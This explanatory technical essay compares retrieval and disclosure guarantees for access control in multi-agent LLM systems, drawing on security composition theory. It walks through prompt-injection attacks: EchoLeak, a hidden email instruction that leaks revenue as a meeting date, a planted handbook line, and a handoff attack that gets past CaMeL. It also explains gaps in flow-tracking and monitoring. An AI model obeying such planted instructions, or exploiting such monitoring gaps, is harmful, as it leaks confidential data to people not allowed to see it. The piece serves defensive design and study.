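# Authorisation guarantees for LLM systems of several agents, and why a proof for one agent does not carry over by itself

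## Agents, permissions and a running example

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Many companies now connect one to their own files so that employees can ask questions about them in plain language. Not every employee is allowed to read every file, so the system must enforce access control, the rules on who may do what with which data, as a database or file server does. For a system with one LLM and one search function, an engineer can prove that, under stated conditions, the search never fetches a document for a user who isn't allowed to read it.

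Newer systems divide the work among several LLM programs, which pass each other tasks and results and often write to a shared memory. The proof then holds only in part. The check on each search still works with any number of programs, as long as every search goes through it and it receives the right user's name. But the proof no longer supports any conclusion about what people end up learning. A passage that the system properly fetched for one person can reach another through a draft, a message or a stored note, and ruling this out takes further premises about where information goes after the search. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes authorisation as a boundary check when there is one agent and as a "flow property" when there are several, meaning that it has to hold at every point where agents fetch, delegate or combine something.

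### Agents, context and retrieval

An LLM agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent's operation as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The agent acts through tools, which are functions such as a database search or an email program. The model only writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out. This separation is important for security because it allows a check between the request and the action.

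In each call, the model has only its training and its context, which is the text that the surrounding software assembles for that call. The context includes instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes the software has added. Nothing inside the context separates text the user is allowed to read from text the user is not, and the model processes both as ordinary text.

Documents usually get into the context by retrieval. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) describes the standard steps. The system converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the most relevant stored passages, inserts them into the prompt and asks the model for an answer. None of these steps checks permissions, so the system can retrieve a salary file for anyone who asks about salaries.

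### One agent and two employees

Suppose a company keeps a handbook, which all its staff may read, and a private salary file. Ana works in human resources (HR) and may read both. Ben may read only the handbook. At first a single retrieval agent serves them. It takes a question, searches the files and replies to whoever asked.

Ana and Ben are principals. Saltzer and Schroeder use this word in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, for any entity to which a computer system grants authorisations. A principal can be a user, a service or an agent, since a company can give an agent its own account and permissions. The policy sets which principal may do what with which data. Here it has three entries: Ana may read the handbook, Ana may read the salary file, and Ben may read the handbook.

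A language model is poorly suited to enforcing the policy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent with broad privileges as both the access mechanism and the access control, so a user may persuade it to retrieve data the user has no right to see. The usual remedy is a reference monitor, a program outside the model that allows or refuses each operation routed through it. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a control from the US standards institute NIST, requires such a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, and a language model clearly fails the last requirement.

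For retrieval, the monitor can be very small. *RAG Authorization*, from the documentation of the permission-checking system OpenFGA, describes a pattern in which a search retrieves candidate documents, the monitor checks whether the user may view each one, and only the permitted documents go to the model. If Ben asks what the head of sales earns, the search returns passages from the salary file, the monitor drops them, and the model answers from the handbook or replies that it found nothing.

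Where a system checks permissions affects whether forbidden material reaches the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a result by Namboothiri that systems which fetch first and check permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested a design that also filtered after the search. It ranked twenty candidates without regard to permission, then dropped the forbidden ones before building the context, and no forbidden item reached the model. Namboothiri's objection, as Liu summarises it, is to letting any learned component handle material before the check. It does not apply to a filter that runs after a plain keyword ranking and before any model reads the results.

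### Who is asking, what they may do, and how the model behaves

When the monitor denies Ben access to the salary file, it relies on authentication, in which another part of the system has already established that he is Ben. Authorisation is the next step, deciding whether the policy permits this principal to take this action. Alignment is the separate question of whether the model behaves as the people responsible for it intend.

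*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication from authorisation because they fail in different ways. A 2025 flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform was an authentication failure. An attacker who knew only someone's email address could impersonate that person and run agents with their privileges, according to Kolhe (2026) in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*. (Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software.) Even a perfect authorisation policy can't prevent this kind of failure, because the monitor applies the policy to the wrong person.

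Good alignment does not fill the gap either, because a model that carefully carries out every legitimate instruction can still put a salary into a message for Ben if nothing in its context indicates that he may not see it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that explicit authorisation controls on agents' actions are necessary however well aligned the models are, and the example supports this conclusion. The model would need information about the policy and about who will read its output, and would have to judge correctly every time, whereas a monitor only has to look up the permission.

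The risk increases with prompt injection, where an agent follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. Somebody might add a line to a handbook page telling the agent to send the salary table to an outside address. If Ben's question brings up that page, the monitor still withholds the salary file. If Ana's question brings it up, the monitor releases the file because Ana may read it, and an agent with an email tool may then send it to that address. Kolhe describes a real attack of this kind, EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions led the assistant to encode sensitive data from the recipient's own files into an outbound web address, and the recipient did not have to open the email. The recipient was authorised to read those files. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

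Prompt injection is only part of the problem, and most of the failures in the running example can happen without an attacker. Tallam points out that even if no agent could be tricked by anything it reads, the system would still have to decide whether the agent that combines two results may see both, and whether the user may see the combination.

### The company adds more agents

The company now adds a writing agent, which drafts reports and messages, and a mailing agent, which sends them. It also adds a shared memory, a store of notes that all the agents can read and write. The retrieval agent passes its findings to the writing agent, which passes finished drafts to the mailing agent. Each transfer of a task, with its instructions and data, is called a handoff. Larger systems often also have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

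Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. The exceptions were coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts worker agents, and some customer-service systems, in which a router passes the query to a specialist. The customer-service systems typically pass on the full original context with the task. Reid and colleagues count that as an advantage because little information is lost. It is a disadvantage for permissions, because the next agent also receives whatever the first one has read.

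Here is one way things can go wrong for Ana and Ben.

| Step | Event | Does the retrieval monitor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for a summary of the pay review, and the retrieval agent fetches the salary file for her | Yes, and Ana may read it |
| 2 | The retrieval agent hands the passages to the writing agent | No |
| 3 | The writing agent drafts Ana's summary and saves a note about it in the shared memory | No |
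| 4 | The next day Ben asks for an overview of next year's budget, and the retrieval agent fetches the handbook for him | Yes, and Ben may read it |
| 5 | The writing agent loads the saved note into its context and drafts Ben's overview | No |
| 6 | Ben reads the overview, which includes the salary of the head of sales | No |

Both of the monitor's decisions were correct, nobody attacked the system, and no agent disobeyed an instruction. The company should also send reads of the shared memory through the monitor, but that would not be enough by itself. The note is a new object that the policy does not mention, so the monitor has no rule to apply until someone extends the salary file's restriction to the note.

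In Liu's experiment, which used 10,000 artificial histories of an assistant that talks with several people, a memory searched by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it built. Two designs that checked who was present before admitting each item put none into 200,000 contexts. The 82% does not estimate the rate in a real office, because the program that generated the histories deliberately planted competing facts about other people. The zero is more informative because it follows from how the designs work, and the experiment only confirms it.

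Salary data can also reach Ben by email, without passing through the memory. Suppose Ana asks the mailing agent to send her summary to "the team", and Ben is on the list. Ana has permission to read the salary file, but as Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. South (2025) describes a similar case in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel, and it may disclose confidential salaries there because it acts under the officer's permissions.

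South's hypothetical case involves only one agent. The problem arises when the person who receives the output is not the person for whom the system ran the search, which can happen with a single agent in a shared channel. It becomes routine when several agents share a memory. It can also arise when people share an agent. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes how a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent, let others use it, and thereby give them access to the records too. Whose authority such an agent should use is a question about delegation, which has its own rules.

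### Two guarantees

Surapani and colleagues suggest considering two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. The retrieval monitor uses only the first graph. It provides the retrieval guarantee: every document fetched for a user is one the policy lets that user read. Every step in the table above satisfies this guarantee.

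What the company presumably wanted is the disclosure guarantee, the stronger claim that what a user receives does not depend on data the user may not read. "Depend" needs a precise meaning, and computer science has one, under the name noninterference. Take two versions of the company's data, D and D′, that agree on everything Ben may read. The handbook is the same in both, but the head of sales earns 90,000 in D and 120,000 in D′. Now let Ana and Ben make the same series of requests, q, in each version. Noninterference for Ben requires that

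Out_Ben(D, q) = Out_Ben(D′, q)

for every such pair of versions and every series of requests, where Out_Ben stands for everything Ben can observe. Since language models usually pick their words partly at random, equality here means that each possible output has the same probability in both versions.

Ben's budget overview fails this test because it contains 90,000 in one version and 120,000 in the other. The definition also covers less obvious leaks. Suppose the writing agent gives no figures but, whenever the salary exceeds 100,000, adds that pay in sales is above the market. Ben still learns whether the salary exceeds 100,000, and a filter that scans outgoing text for salary figures would find nothing to remove.

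Even the original one-agent system can fail to meet the disclosure guarantee. Many keyword searches weight a word by how rare it is across the whole collection. If the salary file changes, those weights shift slightly, and Ben's handbook passages may come back in a different order even though no salary passage has entered the context. Liu proves that forbidden items stay out of the context, but excludes from the guarantee any influence of forbidden text on shared ranking statistics. Most companies can probably tolerate this leak. Some dependence on forbidden data is also deliberate. For example, HR may decide to publish average pay, which is calculated from the salary file. A workable guarantee has to allow such authorised releases, known as declassification.

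The two guarantees also require different evidence. An auditor can show that the retrieval guarantee has failed with a single log that contains an unauthorised fetch. A failure of the disclosure guarantee is harder to show. If Ben's overview gives a salary of 120,000, the figure could have come from the salary file, or the model could have guessed it correctly. To tell which, the auditor has to know what Ben would have received if the file had contained a different number, and a log of a single run does not record that.

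## What is proved for one retrieving agent, and which premises a second agent breaks

Of the two guarantees, the one about retrieval is easy to prove. Write D for the set of all stored documents and Perm(u) for the ones that the policy lets user u read. When u sends a query q, the system puts some documents into the model's context. Call this set C(u, q). The retrieval guarantee is then

C(u, q) ⊆ Perm(u) for every user u and every query q.

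Take a pipeline that filters by permission before it ranks anything. It looks up Perm(u), searches only those documents and keeps the k most relevant, so that

C(u, q) = Top_k(q, Perm(u)).

A ranking function can reorder and shorten the collection it receives but can't add to it, so Top_k(q, S) ⊆ S for any set of documents S. Substituting Perm(u) for S gives the guarantee that Top_k(q, Perm(u)) ⊆ Perm(u).

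The proof holds for every q, so a prompt injection in the query makes no difference, and it assumes nothing about how well the model behaves. It also holds if the agent searches any number of times or has other agents search for the same user, because a union of subsets of Perm(u) is still a subset of Perm(u).

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) use the same condition for systems that several tenants share, where a tenant is a customer or department with its own data. They state that the proof assumes the login service matches each request to the right tenant, nobody changes a document's ownership mark after it enters the store, and the database applies the filter. They also assume the model may reveal anything in its context, so the check has to come before the context is built.

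The design was tested on 300 synthetic documents, 100 each for a finance, an engineering and a legal tenant. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without the permission check, 98–100% of the probes returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. With the check, none did. Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, and 62–80% of these returned another tenant's data without the check and none with it. A correct implementation must block every such passage, so the experiment tests the code more than the theorem. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

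Arceo and Narsing also compared running the agent's loop on the server with running it in the user's own program. The leak rate was zero in both cases, as long as the user's program called the checked search. But a tampered program can call the unchecked search instead, and then the leaks return, so they keep the loop on the server.

### Three places for the check

The guarantee also holds for a filter between the search and the model, like the one Liu tested. The filter passes only Top_k(q, D) ∩ Perm(u) to the model, a subset of Perm(u).

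Namboothiri defines a stricter property, Authorization-First Retrieval, which requires the system to select candidate documents by authorisation before the search ranks any of them. Filtering after ranking therefore violates the property even when no forbidden document reaches the model.

The stricter rule prevents a leak that remains when forbidden passages are filtered out after the search. Suppose the search keeps five passages and Ben asks about sales bonuses. If three of the five come from the salary file, which he may not read, the filter removes them and the model answers from the other two, which come from the handbook. If HR deletes the salary file, the model gets five passages. Ben never sees any forbidden text, but what he receives depends on a forbidden file, and by asking enough questions he could find out whether the company holds a document on some subject. *A Survey of Secure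 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise distinguishes controlling who can access documents from controlling what people can infer from them.

The same crowding makes the search miss more passages as the store grows. In a test by Arceo and Narsing, a late filter found all the passages it should have when the store held 100. With 50,000 it found 0.2%, because other tenants' passages had filled nearly every place in the candidate list. Databases that filter during the search avoid this loss. Arceo and Narsing conclude that a late filter reduces recall but not security. This is true for the retrieval guarantee but, as the bonus example shows, not quite true for the disclosure guarantee.

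Filtering first closes this channel, apart from the shared word statistics that Liu excludes. The argument supports this better than the measurements do. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which permission rules inside the database reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, and a true rate of 0.3% could still produce zero leaks in 1,000.

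Redacting the answer is much worse than either filter, because the model has already read the forbidden document and the retrieval guarantee has failed. Protection then depends on recognising the secret in whatever form the model expresses it. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose memory several people share, includes cases where a system refused or redacted but its wording still revealed or confirmed the protected fact.

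An attacker can also choose the form in which data leaks. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an email to an employee carries a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on that day of the month. The assistant finds revenue of $7 million and drafts a reply that suggests 7 May. The employee sees nothing odd and approves it. A filter that scans for revenue figures misses the leak because the figure appears only as a date.

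### What Fides and CaMeL add

The retrieval guarantee ends once the passages are in the context. Two systems track the data beyond that point using information-flow control. Every piece of data carries a label, and software computes the labels of anything derived from it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft design that attaches labels to data. A label can include the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the intersection of their sets. If only Ana may read the salary file, and both Ana and Ben may read the handbook, then only Ana may read a draft based on both. Before a tool sends anything out, a policy engine checks that all recipients are permitted readers, so an email of this draft to Ben fails the check. The label also records whether the data came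 from a trusted source, and the engine can block important actions that untrusted text may have influenced.

Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which requires that the steps an agent actually carried out would have the same combined public effect if applied to any two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets. This is weaker than noninterference because it ignores why the agent took those steps. If an agent puts a pay review in the staff calendar only when the salary exceeds 100,000, and the entry contains no salary data, explicit secrecy holds, but Ben can still infer from the entry that the salary exceeds 100,000. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would in effect forbid every action with a public result after any tool call that might have read a secret.

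Fides was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With the policies switched on, neither that agent nor Fides fell for any. So the policies provide the security, and Fides mainly helps the agent complete more tasks under them. On the Slack tasks without attacks, the policies cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 93% to 20%, while Fides under the policies achieved 48%.

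CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values to the program. CaMeL tags these values with their sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that planted text can affect which planned branch the program takes but can't add a tool call that the plan doesn't contain. This guarantee alone does not protect confidentiality. CaMeL handles data flow through its tags and separate security policies (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026).

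Bhatt and colleagues say that hidden encodings like the May date can get past those policies. This seems right for a policy that inspects text but doubtful for one that goes by tags, because a date derived from the mailbox would be tagged with the mailbox's permitted readers, however harmless it looks.

But the tags have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to use a salary instead of a bank balance. A program starts with two public flags, both on. If the salary is above 100,000, the program turns the first flag off, and CaMeL tags that flag as secret. If the first flag is still on, the program turns the second one off. With a high salary, this last step never runs, so the second flag stays on and untagged. The program can email an outsider whenever the second flag is on, and the email reveals that the salary is above 100,000.

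CaMeL has no theorem that would rule such cases out. Garby and colleagues prove one for their own small programming language for agents, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. Their theorem is a form of noninterference for random outputs, excluding only what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. A theorem close to the disclosure guarantee is therefore possible for an agent that runs entirely inside one such system. But they note that a flow-tracking guarantee "holds only where the tracking reaches".

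The threat model of Fides also differs from the situation of Ana and Ben. Costa and colleagues trust the user and the agent's configuration. Their adversary plants text in data the tools read and watches the effects of some tool calls. By default, Fides treats replies to the user as harmless and doesn't check them, although the designers note that a system can check them too. That default is reasonable when the user may read everything in the context, but in Ben's case the user is the person the company wants to keep the data from.

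### A disclosure theorem for one agent

For one agent, the proof that gets from retrieval to disclosure is short, but it uses premises that usually go unstated. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that have the same policy and agree on everything u may read. The pipeline filters first and ranks using only the permitted documents, Perm(u). These documents are the same in both versions, so the search returns the same passages and the model gets the same context. The probability of each reply depends only on the context, so every reply has the same probability under D and D′, which is the disclosure guarantee for u. If the agent searches several times, the same argument applies to each step.

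The argument works only under four premises that the retrieval theorem does not contain:

1. The retriever is the only path from the store to the user.
2. Each context serves one user.
3. The requester's identity is fixed, so the person named in the permission check is the person who gets the reply.
4. Nothing persists between sessions.

A single agent can already violate some of these premises. If a company trains its model further on HR files, salary data can reach Ben through the model without any retrieval. Bhatt and colleagues' rule restricts such a model to people who may read every document in its training data, and Microsoft has built a product on this idea. Arceo and Narsing exclude the model's own knowledge from their claims. A second agent adds more ordinary paths for data to leak, since every message it passes on can carry stored data.

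The meeting-date attack works because the assistant uses one context both to retrieve for the employee and to write to the outsider. Bhatt and colleagues propose to retrieve only what all recipients may read, unless the owner explicitly consents to more. In the notation above, this replaces Perm(u) with the intersection of Perm(v) over all recipients v, and the retrieval proof holds unchanged. However, a message to an outsider can then use almost nothing internal. Leaving the separation to the model would be less restrictive, but Reid and colleagues report that leading models systematically fail tests of access control among several users, and fail more as conversations get longer.

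Keeping the identity fixed is easy when Ben talks directly to the retrieval agent. With an orchestrator in between, the monitor may receive the orchestrator's account instead of Ben's. The retrieval theorem still holds, but it then applies to the orchestrator, which may have permission to read far more than Ben. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how agents in a company interact, therefore lists the requester's identity among the things that every delegation must preserve.

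CaMeL assumes that the text it receives as the user's request comes from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues broke this assumption with three agents that each ran CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, in which they had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email and sent the data to the outside address.

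In the larger test, attacks across five models succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. This is a large practical improvement, but all the remaining successes came through a handoff, where the guarantee for each single agent doesn't apply. No attacks succeeded when the agents had to pass instructions and data through separate channels.

### Two agents and one memory

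A shared memory breaks the premise that nothing persists. Suppose Ana and Ben each have their own agent. Both agents use the retriever from the proof, but they share one store of notes, so a salary reaches Ben's budget as it did in the running example. The table compares two versions of the company's data.

| Event | Salary is 90,000 | Salary is 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever fetches for Ana | Salary file | Salary file |
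| Ana's agent saves a note | "Head of sales: 90,000" | "Head of sales: 120,000" |
| The retriever fetches for Ben | Handbook passages | The same handbook passages |
| Ben's agent loads the note | "Head of sales: 90,000" | "Head of sales: 120,000" |
| Ben reads the draft | A budget with 90,000 in it | A budget with 120,000 in it |

The retrieval guarantee holds throughout, and the passages fetched for Ben are identical in the two versions, but his draft differs. The disclosure proof fails at the claim that the model gets the same context in both versions. That claim depends on the premise that only the retrieved passages in the context come from company data, but the note from Ana's session also comes from company data. Once the note persists, the retriever is also no longer the only path from the store to Ben.

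Two agents can keep memory between sessions and still meet the disclosure guarantee if each has a private memory that starts empty and that only its own user's sessions can change. After Ben's first session, his agent's memory depends only on his requests and on documents he may read. The same holds after each later session, as long as the policy stays the same. This argument also applies to Ana's agent. The guarantee fails once the two memories are joined.

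### Is it only a misconfigured memory?

An engineer could argue, with some justification, that the theorem holds and the company has set up its memory badly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers experiments in which a shared memory store returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns each returned entry could each prevent this. An ownership filter would work for the note about the head of sales as long as the system recorded Ana, not the agent that wrote the note, as the owner.

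But companies often share memory on purpose, because it makes agents better at their work. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) built a memory that lets users and agents learn from each other's sessions. Memory private to each pair of user and agent raised the rate of solved tasks by about 4 points over no memory, and their partly shared memory raised it by up to 16. An entry may go only to people for whom it is useful and safe. To enforce this rule, they split each session's record into a protected part, which can produce only private entries, and a reusable part.

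The split worked well for planted private facts, such as a half-finished loan application, which turned up in the wrong place in at most 0.02% of probes. Users' preferences about documents leaked more often, in 0.9–4.8% of probes, depending on the version. Since the protected part can't produce shared entries, these preferences must have ended up in the reusable part. A misplaced preference for a date format is harmless, but a salary could leak in the same way.

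Common setups don't provide the separation either. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) notes that agent frameworks had no standard way to add session control, so one memory could hold the records of all users. Separating tenants wouldn't help Ana and Ben, because they work for the same company. In an experiment in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), all 164 direct reads that crossed an internal boundary succeeded with the tenant's key, and a semantic search leaked in 43.9% of the cases where it should have returned nothing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) calls the problem "structural, not incidental", because an agent saves whatever helps with its tasks and has no mechanism for telling what is safe to share.

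Even if every company configured its memory carefully, the objection would fail because neither theorem distinguishes a good configuration from a bad one. The retrieval theorem has no term for memory, so it holds whether a system keeps private notes, pooled notes or none. The disclosure theorem assumes that nothing persists, so it doesn't apply to any system that keeps notes. To call the pooled store a mistake, the engineer needs a further rule, for example that a note may go only to people who may read everything it came from. That rule is a new premise, and someone has to show that the memory obeys it.

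## Which security properties survive when parts are combined

Suppose the company writes such a rule and proves that each agent and the memory obey it. Whether the whole system also obeys it depends on the kind of property the rule expresses. Some properties always carry over from the parts to the whole, but others can hold for every part and still fail in the combined system.

The retrieval guarantee carries over whether the agents search on behalf of one user or several, because each retrieval comes from exactly one agent. If every agent sends every retrieval through a correct check, the system makes no forbidden retrieval, whatever messages the agents exchange.

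In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define access control as the requirement that, at every step of a run, the requester of an operation currently holds all the rights the operation needs. The timing matters more with several agents, because one agent may withdraw a user's access while another is about to fetch a file for that user.

Access control is a safety property, which means that a violation shows up in a finite part of a single run and nothing later can undo it. But not every safety property carries over from the parts to the whole. Another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. An agent that only reads files obeys this rule, and so does an agent that only writes to the network, but together they can break it. The retrieval guarantee carries over because it applies to each operation separately.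 Enforcing a rule about the order of operations requires a monitor that tracks every agent's operations.

### Noninterference compares runs

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for systems whose users have different clearances. The inputs and outputs of cleared users are secret, and those of everyone else are public. A system satisfies noninterference if, for any sequence of inputs, running it again without the secret inputs produces the same public outputs. The definition given earlier for Ben also compares what one person sees in two runs, but it changes a stored salary instead of deleting inputs.

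Let T be the set of all runs that a system can produce. Noninterference requires that

for every run t in T there is a run t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

Nobody can check this by inspecting t alone, because t is acceptable only if T also contains a suitable t′. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. It classifies systems as good or bad, whereas an ordinary property classifies individual runs.

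A hyperproperty is called k-safety if k finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. For example, suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and the policy forbids the system to output all k shares across its runs. A single run that outputs one share doesn't violate the policy, but k runs that each output a different share do. For a system without randomness, noninterference is 2-safety, because two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs prove a leak.

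Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Engineers can therefore verify noninterference by running two copies with the same public data and different secrets, and showing that the public outputs never differ.

### Two machines that leak only when connected

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that secure systems do not always stay secure when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a compact example.

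Machine A receives secret messages and can send secret messages at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal. It then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it received and sent before "stop" was odd or even.

The announcement reveals nothing about what A received. If A announces "odd", it may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one. An observer can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs, a condition called deducibility security. Machine B, which works the same way except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of sending it, also satisfies this condition.

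Suppose machines A and B are connected so that A's secret messages and its "stop" signal go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Outsiders can still send secret messages to either machine. Suppose also that three messages pass between the machines before "stop".

| | No secret message from outside | One secret message from outside, to A |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between A and B | 3 | 3 |
| A's total | 3 | 4 |
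| B's total | 3 | 3 |
| A announces | Odd | Even |
| B announces | Odd | Odd |

Every message between the machines adds one to both totals. If s messages pass between them, and outsiders send a messages to A and b to B, the totals are s + a and s + b. The announcements differ exactly when a + b is odd. An observer who hears two different announcements therefore knows that an outsider has sent a secret message.

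Neither machine has changed, but once they are connected, the messages each one sends to hide its inputs count equally in both totals, so comparing the announcements cancels them out. The leak depends on traffic in both directions. If B's secret messages went somewhere other than A, B could have sent one that A did not count, so different announcements would not prove anything about the hidden inputs.

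### Restrictiveness

Deducibility security misses a weakness in machine B. A secret message that arrives immediately before "stop" changes what B announces. Machine A can always send one more secret message before it stops, but B doesn't control when "stop" arrives.

McCullough's remedy is a stronger condition, restrictiveness. Call two states of a machine equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and call two sequences of events equivalent if their public events are the same. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

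1. It accepts every input in every state, so a refusal can't carry information.
2. Equivalent inputs take equivalent states to equivalent states.
3. Whatever one state can output, an equivalent state can match with an equivalent sequence of outputs, and the machine again ends in equivalent states.

Machine B fails the second condition. A lone secret message is equivalent to no message, so B's state after receiving one should be equivalent to its state before. Instead, the message changes what B will output after "stop".

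Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive machines produces a restrictive system. They compare two runs of the connected pair that start in equivalent states. By the second condition, equivalent inputs from outside leave each machine in equivalent states. If machine A sends a message to machine B in one run, the third condition means A can send an equivalent sequence in the other. B receives that sequence as input, so its states also remain equivalent by the second condition. The pair therefore meets all three conditions, and engineers can repeat the argument for each machine they add.

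The theorem also allows some parts to go unverified. Brackin and colleagues show that even a malicious program can't leak secrets in such a system, provided it receives data only at or below its own clearance and sends data only to recipients at or above it. In the company, an agent that sends its results only to Ana could misbehave without revealing a salary to Ben. The writing agent would still need to be verified, because it reads material for Ana and also writes for Ben. It is hard to prove that nothing a language model has read for her affects what it writes for him.

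### Which connections preserve which properties

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) studies three ways to connect systems. In a product, the systems run side by side without interacting. In a cascade, one system's output goes to the other. With feedback, the second system's output also returns to the first. All the properties in the table survive a product.

| Property | Requirement | Cascade | Feedback |
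|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret history can occur with any possible public history | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a possible run leaves a possible run | Survives | Survives |
| Generalised noninterference | The secret inputs of any run can occur with the public events of any other run, though the secret outputs may change | Survives | Can fail |

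Each property requires that certain runs exist. In a cascade, the second system only has to accept what the first one sends. With feedback, each system's output must also match the input the other needs at every moment, and this can rule out a run that the property requires. McLean concludes that feedback causes the failure in another of McCullough's examples. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a method for composing systems with feedback.

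Separability survives every kind of combination in the table, but it is very strict because it requires that public events never affect secret ones. Under separability, a public request from Ben could not cause Ana's agent to change a confidential report, even though the change would tell Ben nothing.

In *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, Mantel (2002) derived many such results from a single lemma. Proving that a combined system is secure involves changing the secret events in a run, repairing each part's run so that its public events stay the same, and merging the repaired runs. The merge may fail if repairing one part's run changes a message that the other part has already used. The lemma covers cases where neither part's repairs affect the other, where only one part's repairs do, and where both parts' repairs do but extra conditions are met. Mantel used it to find a new property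 that survives every connection, even though it is weaker than one that an earlier paper had called the weakest possible.

Mantel also shows that components that handle only secret or only public events satisfy most of these properties automatically, though some properties require mild conditions. Engineers can therefore focus on the components that handle both.

The company's chain from retrieval agent to writing agent to mailing agent is a cascade. It stops being one if the writing agent sends a question back to the retrieval agent, because that creates feedback. An orchestrator that assigns tasks and receives results also creates feedback, as does a memory that two agents read and write. So the theorems about cascades cover few of the systems that companies would want to build.

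These theorems also fall short of the disclosure guarantee because they concern which runs are possible, not how probable they are. Suppose an agent gives Ben the true salary 99 times in 100 and a random figure otherwise. Every figure is possible whatever the salary is, so the agent can satisfy a condition about possibilities while telling Ben nearly everything. Clarkson and Schneider give a related example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but if a programmer removes the first two options, it always outputs the secret. An engineer who turns off the randomness in a model's choice of words removes possible runs in the same way.

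The disclosure guarantee requires equal probabilities, so it rules out the agent that is right 99 times in 100. But proving equal probabilities for each part does not prove them for the combined system. McLean describes two machines that, under certain assumptions about speed, each publish a particular message half the time regardless of the secret inputs. When the machines are connected in a feedback loop, the chance that both publish the message is 25% without secret inputs and zero if someone floods the system with them. This difference creates a channel that carries about a sixth of a bit per use.

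### What a monitor of single runs cannot see

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to LLM agents. In its example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy, but not why the user is busy. If a certain busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers a free slot at 10. If it holds a confidential interview, the assistant offers a free slot at 11. The user is free at both 10 and 11 in either case. Each offer is fine by itself, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy.

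Let D(t) be the part of the context that the agent may use in run t, here the free and busy times. Let α(t) be the part of its reply that matters to the policy, such as the slot it offers. The rule is that

if two runs t and t′ have the same task and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. A system that can produce only one run, t, obeys the rule, because comparing t with itself can't reveal a difference. Flagging t would therefore be a false alarm. Since t could be any run, the monitor can never flag anything, however capable the model it uses.

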